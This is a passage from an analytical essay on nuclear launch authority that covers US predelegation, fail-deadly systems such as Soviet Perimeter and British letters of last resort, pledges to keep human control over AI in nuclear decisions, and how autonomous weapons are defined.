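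In 1958 James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, compared a draft of the instructions with what Eisenhower had approved. His *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* shows how hard it was to define an emergency in advance. The draft defined an attack as a major hostile assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat, yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. It let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack came from the Soviet bloc or China. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The draft also allowed commanders to strike attacking forces inside Soviet-bloc territory, which Lay thought might amount to retaliation if the weapons involved were long-range. Bundy's summary suggests the final rules were tighter on such strikes, but part of the detailed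 text is still secret.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* is a partly declassified copy of the instructions that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent to Strategic Air Command. It assumes that the president would know as much about a nuclear attack as the Pentagon did, so he would order any retaliation himself unless immediate communication with him was impossible. The commander had to make sure he did not assume authority "through accident or misinformation", and he could keep it only until he could communicate with the president or a successor.

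Many of the weapons were on allied soil, which created a further difficulty. In June 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the instructions were bound to leak, and that allies might then restrict the use of American weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower made the use of nuclear weapons to defend forces on foreign territory subject to any agreements with the host country. But Lay noticed that one clause no longer required the host's consent and referred only to "applicable agreements or understandings", so a country that had signed nothing on the subject might have had no say.

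### Furtherance and what came after

John Kennedy learned of the instructions before he took office and left them in force. On 26 March 1964 Johnson approved a simplified version, code-named Furtherance. Later that year Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent for president, spoke publicly about predelegation, and Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

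Notes of a White House meeting on 14 October 1968, published in Burr (2012), *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, show that Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied whichever of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson, "This was dangerous", and the Joint Chiefs all supported a change. Johnson approved the change the next day. Commanders could now limit their response and direct it at the country responsible, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

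The plan had become surprisingly indiscriminate. A draft from February 1957, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, on the website The President and the Bomb, limited any use to the necessary weapons and military targets. The instructions to Strategic Air Command allowed retaliation only against the enemy identified as responsible. The most likely explanation for the change is the war plan that commanders would have carried out. The first integrated American plan, completed in 1960, provided for one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. Its successor let the president hold back strikes on particular countries, but Burr infers that the 1964 Furtherance instructions did not explicitly tell commanders to spare China. A general acting for a dead president may therefore have had fewer choices than the president would have had.

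The 1968 instructions also told the heads of Strategic Air Command, continental air defense and the commands in Europe and the Pacific how to pass on their "personal authority" if they were unavailable. The precaution makes sense because an enemy who knows about predelegation has a reason to attack the commanders as well. But it also meant that more officers might have ended up with the power to fire than a list of authorized commanders would show.

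Feaver and Geers report that up to seven commanders held launch authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements. Unnamed sources said in 1998 that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, but the White House declined to comment. Knight-Boyle quotes a 2024 Pentagon report that reaffirms the president as the sole authority over nuclear use. This does not rule out delegation, because a commander who follows advance instructions is also acting on the president's authority.

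Much of what remains secret concerns the limits on commanders. In the memorandum to Strategic Air Command, censors removed almost everything under the headings for operational limitations. In 2001, the Defense Department apparently opposed full release of Eisenhower's instructions because some of the text related to war plans still in effect. Other deletions are harder to justify. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, censors cut words from the opening paragraph that they left in the otherwise matching paragraph of the Strategic Air Command memorandum. Outsiders can therefore say a good deal about who had authority but much less about how tightly the instructions restricted it.

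### The alternatives to predelegation

Feaver and Geers defend predelegation mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. One is the legal line of succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. An attack on Washington might kill most of these people or cut them off, and few of the survivors would know enough about the war plans to manage a nuclear war. Officials did not always follow the legal order even on paper. At a meeting in March 1964, President Johnson's military aide recorded that power would pass from the president to the vice president and then to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. The vice presidency was vacant at the time, so the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

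Power could instead pass automatically down the military chain of command, from the defense secretary to the highest-ranking surviving officer. Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would agree to this or that the Supreme Court would uphold it. An automatic transfer could also produce "multiple presidents" if communications with different officials failed, recovered and failed again. Predelegation avoids the constitutional problem because the president keeps the legal authority.

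Delegating authority in advance is also cheap. Feaver and Geers think that a communications network able to survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if it could be built at all, whereas written instructions cost almost nothing. The president can make the instructions as broad or as narrow as he likes. He can take back control only when communications return, because a commander who has lost contact with Washington, and may therefore use the authority, cannot receive an order withdrawing it. Even then, Feaver and Geers expect the return to civilian control to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

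Their other objections concern what the president must decide beforehand, including how far down the chain of command to delegate and how much latitude to give officers in situations nobody can clearly foresee. Narrow instructions may not fit the war that actually happens, and broad ones leave the most important decision of the war to an officer. Officers may also judge differently from civilians, for instance by firing to save their forces when a president would accept the loss to keep the war from spreading. The president must also decide how much to reveal. An enemy who does not know about predelegation may think that killing the president would disarm the country, but an enemy who knows the details can look for ways to defeat the arrangement.

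### Codes that work without Washington

Feaver and Geers's most serious objection follows from the purpose of predelegation, which is to allow a launch when all contact with political leaders has failed. The commander must therefore already have everything he needs to issue a valid launch order, including any codes that authenticate it or unlock the weapons. If he lacked one of them, an enemy could prevent a launch by killing whoever held it.

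Crews who receive a commander's order can check its codes, but they cannot check whether the president is dead or an attack has taken place, the conditions that make the order lawful. A lawful order and an unlawful one contain the same codes and arrive over the same links, so a commander who can give one can also give the other. Better encryption does not help, because it proves only that the order came from someone entitled to hold the codes.

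Authorizing several commanders makes it more likely that one will survive, but it also adds people who might misuse the authority. As an invented example, suppose each of seven commanders has a 30% chance of surviving an attack and being able to act, and a 0.1% chance of misusing his authority, independently of the others. Compared with a single commander, the chance that at least one can order a reply rises from 30% to about 92%, and the chance of misuse rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. If two commanders had to agree, the chance of misuse would fall to about two in 100,000, but the chance of a reply would fall to 67%. The chance of a reply would be lower still if the survivors could not reach each other, so requiring agreement brings back some of the dependence on communications that predelegation is meant to remove.

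Curtis LeMay's career shows how much the arrangement relies on the commander. As head of Strategic Air Command, he argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed he had in effect gained this authority. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviet Union gathering its bombers to attack, he would "knock the shit out of them" before they took off.

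No declassified instruction would have allowed LeMay to strike because Soviet aircraft were massing at their bases. The instructions his command later received allowed retaliation only after a nuclear attack on the United States, and only if communications had failed. In his example, the aircraft have not yet attacked and nothing prevents him from calling the president. The instructions also warned against acting through accident or misinformation, but that warning would not have covered him, since his information might have been correct and he meant to strike deliberately because he disagreed with the rule about when to fire.

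LeMay never carried out the threat, and a blunt remark to a commission is weak evidence of what he would have done in a crisis. Eisenhower was confident that his commanders would not exceed their instructions, and none of them ever used a nuclear weapon without authority. But none of them faced a nuclear attack with the president out of reach, so their record comes from easier conditions than those for which Eisenhower wrote the instructions.

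### Assertive and delegative control

Political scientists describe two ways of organizing a nuclear force. Under assertive control, which favors "never", political leaders keep the weapons centralized so that nobody can use them without an order. Under delegative control, which favors "always", lower-ranking commanders have both the authority and the ability to use them.

Arceneaux (2019) objects in *Beyond the Rubicon* that this division treats the choice as fixed. Any state that intends to fire its weapons must eventually hand them, ready for use, to the people who launch them, so he classifies states by when they do this. Delegative states do so in peacetime, while assertive states wait until late in a crisis, often after heavy fighting. He places conditional control between them, where leaders control the weapons tightly in peacetime but delegate quickly once a crisis begins.

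Arceneaux's categories describe the ability to fire, which is different from permission. American submarine crews had the ability but not the permission before they received coded controls in about 1997. A general with advance permission but no codes for his locked weapons would have been unable to fire them. Predelegation helps the "always" side of the dilemma only when the person who has permission is also able to fire.

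The United States could delegate more authority over nuclear weapons as tension rose. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, received prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. In 1964 Johnson approved the release of American nuclear air defense weapons to Canadian forces in a surprise attack or at Defcon 1, the alert level that meant a state of war. Tying delegation to the alert level limits the danger in peacetime, but it gives more people the power to fire when warnings are most confusing and everyone is most afraid.

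### How other states time the handover

Arceneaux classifies Russia and North Korea as conditional and China as assertive. He expects that early in a crisis Russia would move warheads from twelve central storage sites to bases where troops can mount them, and would probably remove the coded locks. This account fits Russia's shorter-range weapons better than its long-range missiles, many of which stay ready to launch in peacetime. In North Korea, a party committee holds the warheads until the leader releases them, and Arceneaux finds no evidence of coded locks. He thinks Kim Jong Un would probably delegate quickly, because North Korean doctrine emphasizes striking first.

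China has historically stored its warheads apart from its missiles and spread them across different sites. A political commissar guards each store and releases warheads only on instructions from the top leadership. Arceneaux expects China to hand over usable weapons only late in a crisis, probably after extensive conventional fighting, which makes accidental or unauthorized use much less likely. This arrangement suits land-based missiles, but a missile submarine must carry its warheads on patrol.

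Pakistan's system seems closer to conditional control. The country has developed its own coded locks, but its forces may be able to bypass them in a crisis. Pakistan turned down American locks because it feared that they would contain hidden technology to disable its weapons. Britain also declined American locks, but because it trusted its officers not to fire without political approval.

To explain such differences, Arceneaux interviewed political and military leaders in India, Pakistan and South Africa. His theory considers whether a state faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, whether its government faces domestic threats, and how independent its military is. He finds that most nuclear states try to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorized use, but a severe conventional threat leads them to put reliability first. By this reasoning, Pakistan has more reason than India to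 delegate early in a conflict between them because its conventional forces are weaker, although India must also plan for a war with China.

Arceneaux argues that early delegation can lead to nuclear use even if neither side crosses the other's red lines. Suppose Russia fears a NATO intervention and begins to send warheads to its bases. More officers can now use a weapon, with or without permission. Western intelligence agencies see the warheads moving but cannot tell whether Russia is preparing to attack or only protecting itself. If NATO, or Ukraine with its help, strikes the weapons to prevent their use, Russia has a reason to fire the rest before it loses them. He describes a similar sequence in Korea that starts with a large American and South Korean military exercise. Each step in these scenarios is a reasonable reaction to the one before, but the scenarios are inferred from incentives,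 and no such crisis has yet ended in nuclear use.

The counterargument is that keeping control at the top can also provoke an attack because, as Feaver told the Senate, a force that a first strike could disable tempts an enemy to strike early. Arceneaux accepts that assertive control creates this vulnerability. He also cites analysts who worry that American operations in a war with China could damage China's ability to retaliate and give its leaders a reason to escalate before they lost it. Assertive control would then stop a frightened commander from firing early, but the country's leader could still do so out of the same fear.

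Kenneth Waltz and other optimists about the spread of nuclear weapons doubt that either danger is so great. They argue that even a small arsenal deters attack, because no enemy can be sure of destroying all of it. If leaders fully believed this, they would have little reason to delegate early. Arceneaux answers that a government may trust its weapons to deter a nuclear attack and still fear a conventional strike that would cripple its arsenal. North Korea's plans fit Arceneaux's view better than Waltz's. If he is right, the states with most to fear from a first strike are also the most likely to hand out usable weapons early, and outsiders have had little success in changing how they do this. Arceneaux therefore suggests reducing the threat to these states, for example by not talking about overthrowing a nuclear-armed government or by keeping fewer troops near its border. He warns, however,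 that pulling back too far could invite a conventional attack.

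## What a weapon does when no order comes

Designers of any plan for a dead or unreachable leader must decide in advance what the system does when no message arrives. A crew that hears nothing from headquarters may have lost its leaders, or only its radio link. In either case, a fail-safe system does not fire, while a fail-deadly system fires or passes the power to fire to somebody else.

A fail-deadly system has to monitor a signal that normally never stops, such as an open line to headquarters, and act when that signal ends. It cannot treat the absence of a launch order as a trigger, because no launch order arrives on an ordinary day.

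An enemy can stop a fail-safe force from firing by cutting its communications, which violates "always." Making the force fail-deadly instead violates "never," because a cable fault can then set it off. Conventional drones that lose contact with their operators also need a default, and the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) proposes a binding fail-safe rule for them.

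### Bombers that turned back

Strategic Air Command originally called its positive control launch procedure "Fail Safe." Bombers that had taken off on warning flew toward their targets as far as an assigned point outside enemy territory. Crews turned back there unless they had received and verified a coded order to attack.

The procedure let the bombers get safely off the ground without committing them to an attack. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, so the president could launch the aircraft on a doubtful warning and decide later whether to attack. If the warning proved false, the launch would have used some fuel and perhaps frightened the Soviet Union.

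Turning back when no order came weakened the "always" side of the dilemma. If, hypothetically, each crew had a 10% chance of missing a genuine order, about one bomber in ten would have gone home in the middle of a nuclear war. A large fleet could tolerate that, and repeating the order over several radios would have reduced the number that turned back. But an enemy who jammed every radio could have turned back the whole force.

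Positive control only kept a crew from attacking when no order arrived. A crew that received a false order with valid codes would have attacked. Once a crew had accepted an order, the default reversed, and the attack would go ahead unless another message stopped it. If the radio failed after that point, the bomber could not be recalled, whereas the same failure before the order would have sent it home.

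### Britain's sealed letters

A new British prime minister handwrites the same letter to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. The Navy keeps each copy sealed in a safe on board and destroys it unread when the prime minister leaves office.

In normal times a submarine fires only on an authenticated order from the prime minister. A commander who loses contact with Britain makes a secret series of checks, which reportedly includes listening for BBC Radio 4. If he concludes from them that the government no longer exists, he opens the letter. According to most accounts, its instructions may be to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or put himself under an ally's command.

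Neither label quite fits this arrangement, because after a prolonged silence the commander turns to an instruction that only the prime minister knew. An attacker who kills the prime minister cannot tell whether that instruction is to fire. A prime minister can therefore decide against retaliation without weakening deterrence, as long as the decision stays secret. A British letter can forbid firing, whereas American predelegation gave generals permission to fire under stated conditions.

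### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles, fired from submarines near the coast, could kill them before they could respond. In 1974 Soviet engineers began developing Perimeter, a system often called Dead Hand in the West. It entered service in January 1985. Its best documented part is a command rocket that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. The rocket flies over the country and broadcasts launch orders to the missiles below. The United States had similar rockets as a backup for relaying orders.

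Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, described the rest of the system to *Wired* magazine:

1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it is semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they find signs of one, the system tests its communication links to the General Staff's war room. If the links work, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. Its designers took this to mean that officials who could order a reply were still alive.
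4. If the links are dead, the system transfers launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The duty officers then decide whether to launch the command rockets. David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote about the system, says there were three officers. On this account, silence has an effect only after an official has activated the system and its sensors have detected an explosion. Even then, it gives the officers the power to launch but does not start a launch itself.

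Other accounts conflict with this one. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a system that would automatically launch all missiles even if every leader was dead. Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff adviser, said the same year that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. In 1993 Vitaly Katayev, who had worked on arms policy for the Communist Party, called the system "definitely operational" by the early 1980s but not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, from a Soviet rocket institute, said that designers had produced an automatic version but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

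Hoffman's account resolves part of the conflict. He says that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic system, rejected it as crazy and built one that kept duty officers in the system. Danilevich and Surikov may have been describing the rejected design, and Katayev and Yarynich the one that entered service. Hoffman's account does not explain Korobushin's version. Some of the confusion also comes from the word "automatic". Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said in 1993 that the command rockets could fire many missiles without any action by local crews. Perimeter could therefore be automatic at the silo and still need a human decision in the bunker.

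Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, also says that a launch requires human action. This account seems the most probable, though no outsider has been able to inspect the system. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still operating.

### How much silence proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why a designer would want more than a dead line before transferring launch authority. Suppose that in a given crisis the chance of decapitation is 1 in 1,000, and that decapitation always cuts the link. Suppose also that the link fails innocently 1 time in 100. These rates, and all the others in this calculation, are invented. The probability of decapitation, given silence, is

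(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9%. In 100,000 such crises, 100 would involve decapitation and a dead link. Another 999 would involve a dead link and living leaders. A bunker crew that treated silence as proof of decapitation would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

Now suppose there is also a sensor that always detects a decapitating attack and gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. If its errors are independent of the link's, it will give a false alarm in about one of the 999 innocent silences. That leaves 100 real attacks and about one false alarm, so the probability of decapitation rises to about 99% when the link is silent and the sensor gives an alarm.

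This second figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that innocent link failures are independent of whatever triggers the sensor. An earthquake, for example, can both shake a seismic sensor and break a cable. The table shows what happens if some innocent link failures have a cause that also triggers the sensor.

| Share of innocent link failures that also trigger the sensor through a shared cause (illustrative) | Probability of decapitation when the link is dead and the sensor reports an attack |
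|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| Half | 17% |
| All | 9% |

In the bottom row, the sensor adds no information beyond the dead link itself. Engineers would struggle to establish which row applies. To be reasonably confident that shared causes account for fewer than 1 failure in 100, they would need to examine about 300 innocent link failures and find no shared cause in any of them. Even then, peacetime failures might not resemble wartime ones.

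Perimeter's several kinds of sensor offer some protection against false alarms, because an earthquake does not produce radiation. But a real nuclear explosion, from an accident with a Soviet warhead or a limited strike on one base, could trigger every sensor and cut the lines to Moscow while the leaders were still alive. The sensors only detect explosions, so the officers in the bunker would have to infer the cause and whether the leaders had survived.

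An enemy could also cause the loss of contact. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. If a hacker cut the link and corrupted the sensor data, the two failures would share a cause and so would not be independent.

Activating the system only in a crisis helps less than it might seem to, because crises also break communication links. If the chance of decapitation has risen to 1 in 10, silence alone implies a probability of about 92% that it has happened. If bombing and jamming also raise the rate of innocent failure to 1 in 5, that probability falls to 36%.

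Waiting can partly replace a second sensor, because engineers repair most broken links. If only 1 innocent failure in 100 lasts for several days, a silence that long raises the original 1 in 1,000 chance to about 91%. A hidden British submarine can wait that long. Soviet officers in charge of fixed silos could not count on having that long, because further strikes might destroy their missiles.

### Whether a fail-deadly system calms leaders

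Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against hasty decisions. Without it, a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning would have had only minutes to choose between firing, perhaps by mistake, and risking being killed before he could retaliate. He could instead switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he was killed. Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, quoted by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

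The same argument can be made using the threshold for firing on a warning. In the earlier example, failing to fire in time caused 250 units of extra harm, and the threshold was 80%. If Perimeter cut that extra harm to 25 units, the threshold would rise to almost 98%.

Soviet secrecy supports this reading, because a system the enemy has never heard of cannot deter him but can still reassure the leaders who own it.

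Calming leaders would reduce the danger only if they behaved differently as a result, and nobody has good evidence that they did. Suppose that a leader who receives a false warning would fire 5% of the time. If Perimeter cut this to 1% but caused a mistaken launch of its own in 0.1% of such cases, the total risk would fall to about 1.1%. If the leader trusted Perimeter too little to wait, the risk would rise to 5.1%. These hypothetical numbers illustrate where the disagreement lies. Engineers can try to reduce the 0.1%, but the larger reduction, from 5% to 1%, depends on whether a frightened leader trusts the system enough to wait.

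A leader who activates Perimeter also hands the decision to officers who know less than he does. If he survives but loses contact, he may be unable to stop them, even if he has begun to negotiate. Danilevich said that efficient early warning and missiles kept readier to launch had made automatic triggers unnecessary. A country whose submarines an enemy cannot find can also reassure its leaders without giving up a fail-safe default.

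Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system of its own, because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to react. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), propose strengthening the forces that can survive a first strike. That seems the better remedy where a country can afford it, since it reduces the fear of decapitation without creating the risk that a machine will launch on a false alarm.

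### Automated threats as a means of coercion

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that handing the launch decision to a computer could have a similar effect.

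Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three samples in Britain: 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version of the threat, Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft. In the second, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses them. Under this explicit threat, either Putin would control the launch or an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Members of the public read one of these two explicit threats, while the MPs read both in random order.

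In the first public sample, respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. They put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% when he controlled it.

The second sample was a harder test, because Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

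MPs reacted differently. Their estimates of the chance of nuclear use did not differ meaningfully, at 39.1% under the automated threat and 38.5% under the human one, and they did not think an accident significantly more likely under the automated threat. They were still about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, but the shift on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18 points.

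The result for MPs fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought that an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to excuse. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither.

The scenario also avoided a large practical difficulty by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this without revealing software that the enemy might then attack, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it would have an incentive to bluff. The participants all came from one country and were asked about one adversary, and answering a survey is very different from making a decision under attack. The experiment gives some reason to think that automation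 could strengthen a threat, but little basis for predicting how a cabinet would respond.

The imagined Russian system is also more dangerous than Perimeter as Yarynich described it. Conventional missiles or aircraft could trigger it while Russia's leaders were alive and in full contact with their forces, and no duty officer would have to agree.

### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the United Nations that they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That year's American nuclear review promised a "human in the loop" for such actions. Wider agreement on this wording has been harder to reach. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reports that similar language appeared in a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI but not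 in the final text, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The statement was the two countries' first of its kind, but it was not binding and included no way to check compliance.

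In section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress said that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The provision, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, names three safeguards: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The first two matter because an AI fault could corrupt a weapon or authenticate a false order even if AI never makes a launch decision. But AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the section under the title "Sense of Congress", a form that normally states an opinion and creates no enforceable duty.

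Newer statements have been broader and vaguer. After Donald Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Chinese account said that AI must stay under human control, while the American one announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure includes enforcement or verification. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This is one official's account, and it does not define "major".

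Russia took part in a three-way summit in Shenzhen the same day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

The promises also leave open how much control a human must have. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would satisfy a promise that a person decides, because officers in the bunker decide. A British letter written years before the war would satisfy it too. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and China cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Without a shared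 definition, the Biden-Xi statement most clearly excludes a fully automatic launch.

### A human decision on machine-made information

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on military AI, supports requiring a human to make the launch decision, but he says this protects only the last step. By the time a president sees the options, AI may already have chosen which sensor data to highlight, summarized the intelligence and ranked those options. Some of these tools may belong to conventional forces, so the president's advisers might not know AI was involved. Shanahan warns that errors could pass from one system to the next, and that people under stress tend to trust machines too much.

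The Soviet Union had an early version of this problem. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave the program selective data that tended to confirm their fears. VRYAN could not launch weapons, but its biased results influenced people who could and contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

Stanislav Petrov's decision in the same year shows what an independent human can add. On 26 September a Soviet warning system reported an American attack. Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a computer error and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly have begun with so few missiles. His judgement helped because it drew on something besides the computer's conclusion. An officer whose background intelligence, satellite report and recommended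 response all came from connected AI systems would have less to compare the warning with, so adding him would be like adding the sensor in the bottom row of the table.

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state planned to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal launch procedures, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). His remark suggests that the influence on information that Shanahan described has reached the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, though it does not show that AI has any part in authorizing a launch.

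AI could also improve that information. Supporters expect it to detect real attacks more reliably and produce fewer false alarms, which would give a president more time to think. Shanahan accepts that this is possible, but it is hard to test because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Developers have to train warning systems on simulations, and a system may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations.

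The Arms Control Association recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use, with a person carrying information from one to the other. This would stop a software fault from spreading directly into the launch system, but the person might still pass on a convincing false report. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, and to study the indirect effects of AI before a crisis. Disclosure would at least let a president know when two reports that seem to confirm each other come from the same model, though he would still have only minutes to decide what to do.

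## The dilemma in weapons that select their own targets

A nuclear crew waits for an order to carry out a particular strike, whereas the commander of an autonomous weapon gives the order before the weapon finds its targets. "Always" means that the weapon attacks any valid target it finds within its mission, even when it has lost contact with its operator or has only seconds to act. "Never" means that it attacks nothing else. The weapon fails on "always" if it lets an enemy tank drive past, and on "never" if it hits a bus, a friendly vehicle or a surrendering soldier.

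The two demands conflict in the targeting software because its designers must decide how closely an object has to resemble a target before the weapon fires. In a hypothetical area with 100 enemy vehicles and 900 other objects, a weapon on a lenient setting might attack 95 of the vehicles and 9 of the other objects, while on a strict setting it might attack 70 vehicles and 1 other object. A better sensor could improve both results, just as a third key did for missile launches, but the designers would still have to choose a setting.

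A setting that works in one place can be badly wrong in another. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects were enemy vehicles, the lenient weapon would hit nine or ten of them and about ten other objects, so roughly half its attacks would be mistakes.

### Three degrees of human involvement

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets American policy on these weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive classifies a weapon mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how advanced its technology is.

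A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier chooses a tank, locks the missile onto it and fires, and software then guides the missile.

An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Patriot air defense system can work this way, firing automatically at objects that meet preset criteria. CNA (2018), an American military research organization, calls Patriot's functions automated rather than autonomous, but the directive's categories depend on what the operator does.

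An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous but also says that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out everything else, including its route and how to strike. Both statements can be true, because the directive's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets by itself. But CSIS gives no details of how the V2U chooses targets in combat, so the label deserves some caution.

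The boundaries are less clear than the definitions suggest. If an operator selects a column of twenty vehicles as a group, a semi-autonomous weapon may still choose which ones to hit. A mine explodes without anyone choosing its victim, yet the directive excludes mines. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that assigns targets to other weapons, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors an update.

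Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Applying this to a weapon would change it from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

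### Judging a target instead of checking an order

A coded lock on a nuclear weapon compares the code it receives with one that somebody chose in advance. Engineers can make a chance match as unlikely as they like, because each extra binary digit halves the odds. Encryption can also prove that a genuine commander activated an autonomous weapon, but it cannot prove that a target is a tank, because there is no stored answer to compare the target with. The software has to determine whether the object in front of the sensor fits a description, perhaps the shape and heat of a tank. A tractor under a tarpaulin may fit by accident, and an enemy can build a decoy that fits.

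In nuclear command, a president must judge whether a warning is real, while in an autonomous weapon, software must make a similar judgment about every possible target.

Authority also takes a different form, because a commander authorizes attacks on a class of targets within a set area and period. The directive requires tests to show that a weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that it will break off or request operator input if it can't. Suppose a commander authorizes attacks on armored vehicles inside a ten-kilometer square for two hours. If the weapon destroys an armored ambulance there after one hour, the attack falls within a genuine order but is still a terrible mistake, because the commander's description was too broad. If the weapon misidentifies a bus as an armored vehicle, the description was adequate but the recognition failed. Both errors can happen without a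 thief or a rogue officer, the people nuclear locks are meant to stop.

Eisenhower's commanders also acted on conditions written in advance, but a general could notice when events did not fit them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls autonomous systems brittle because they cannot step outside their programming and use common sense. They may outperform people in normal conditions but fail badly in conditions nobody planned for.

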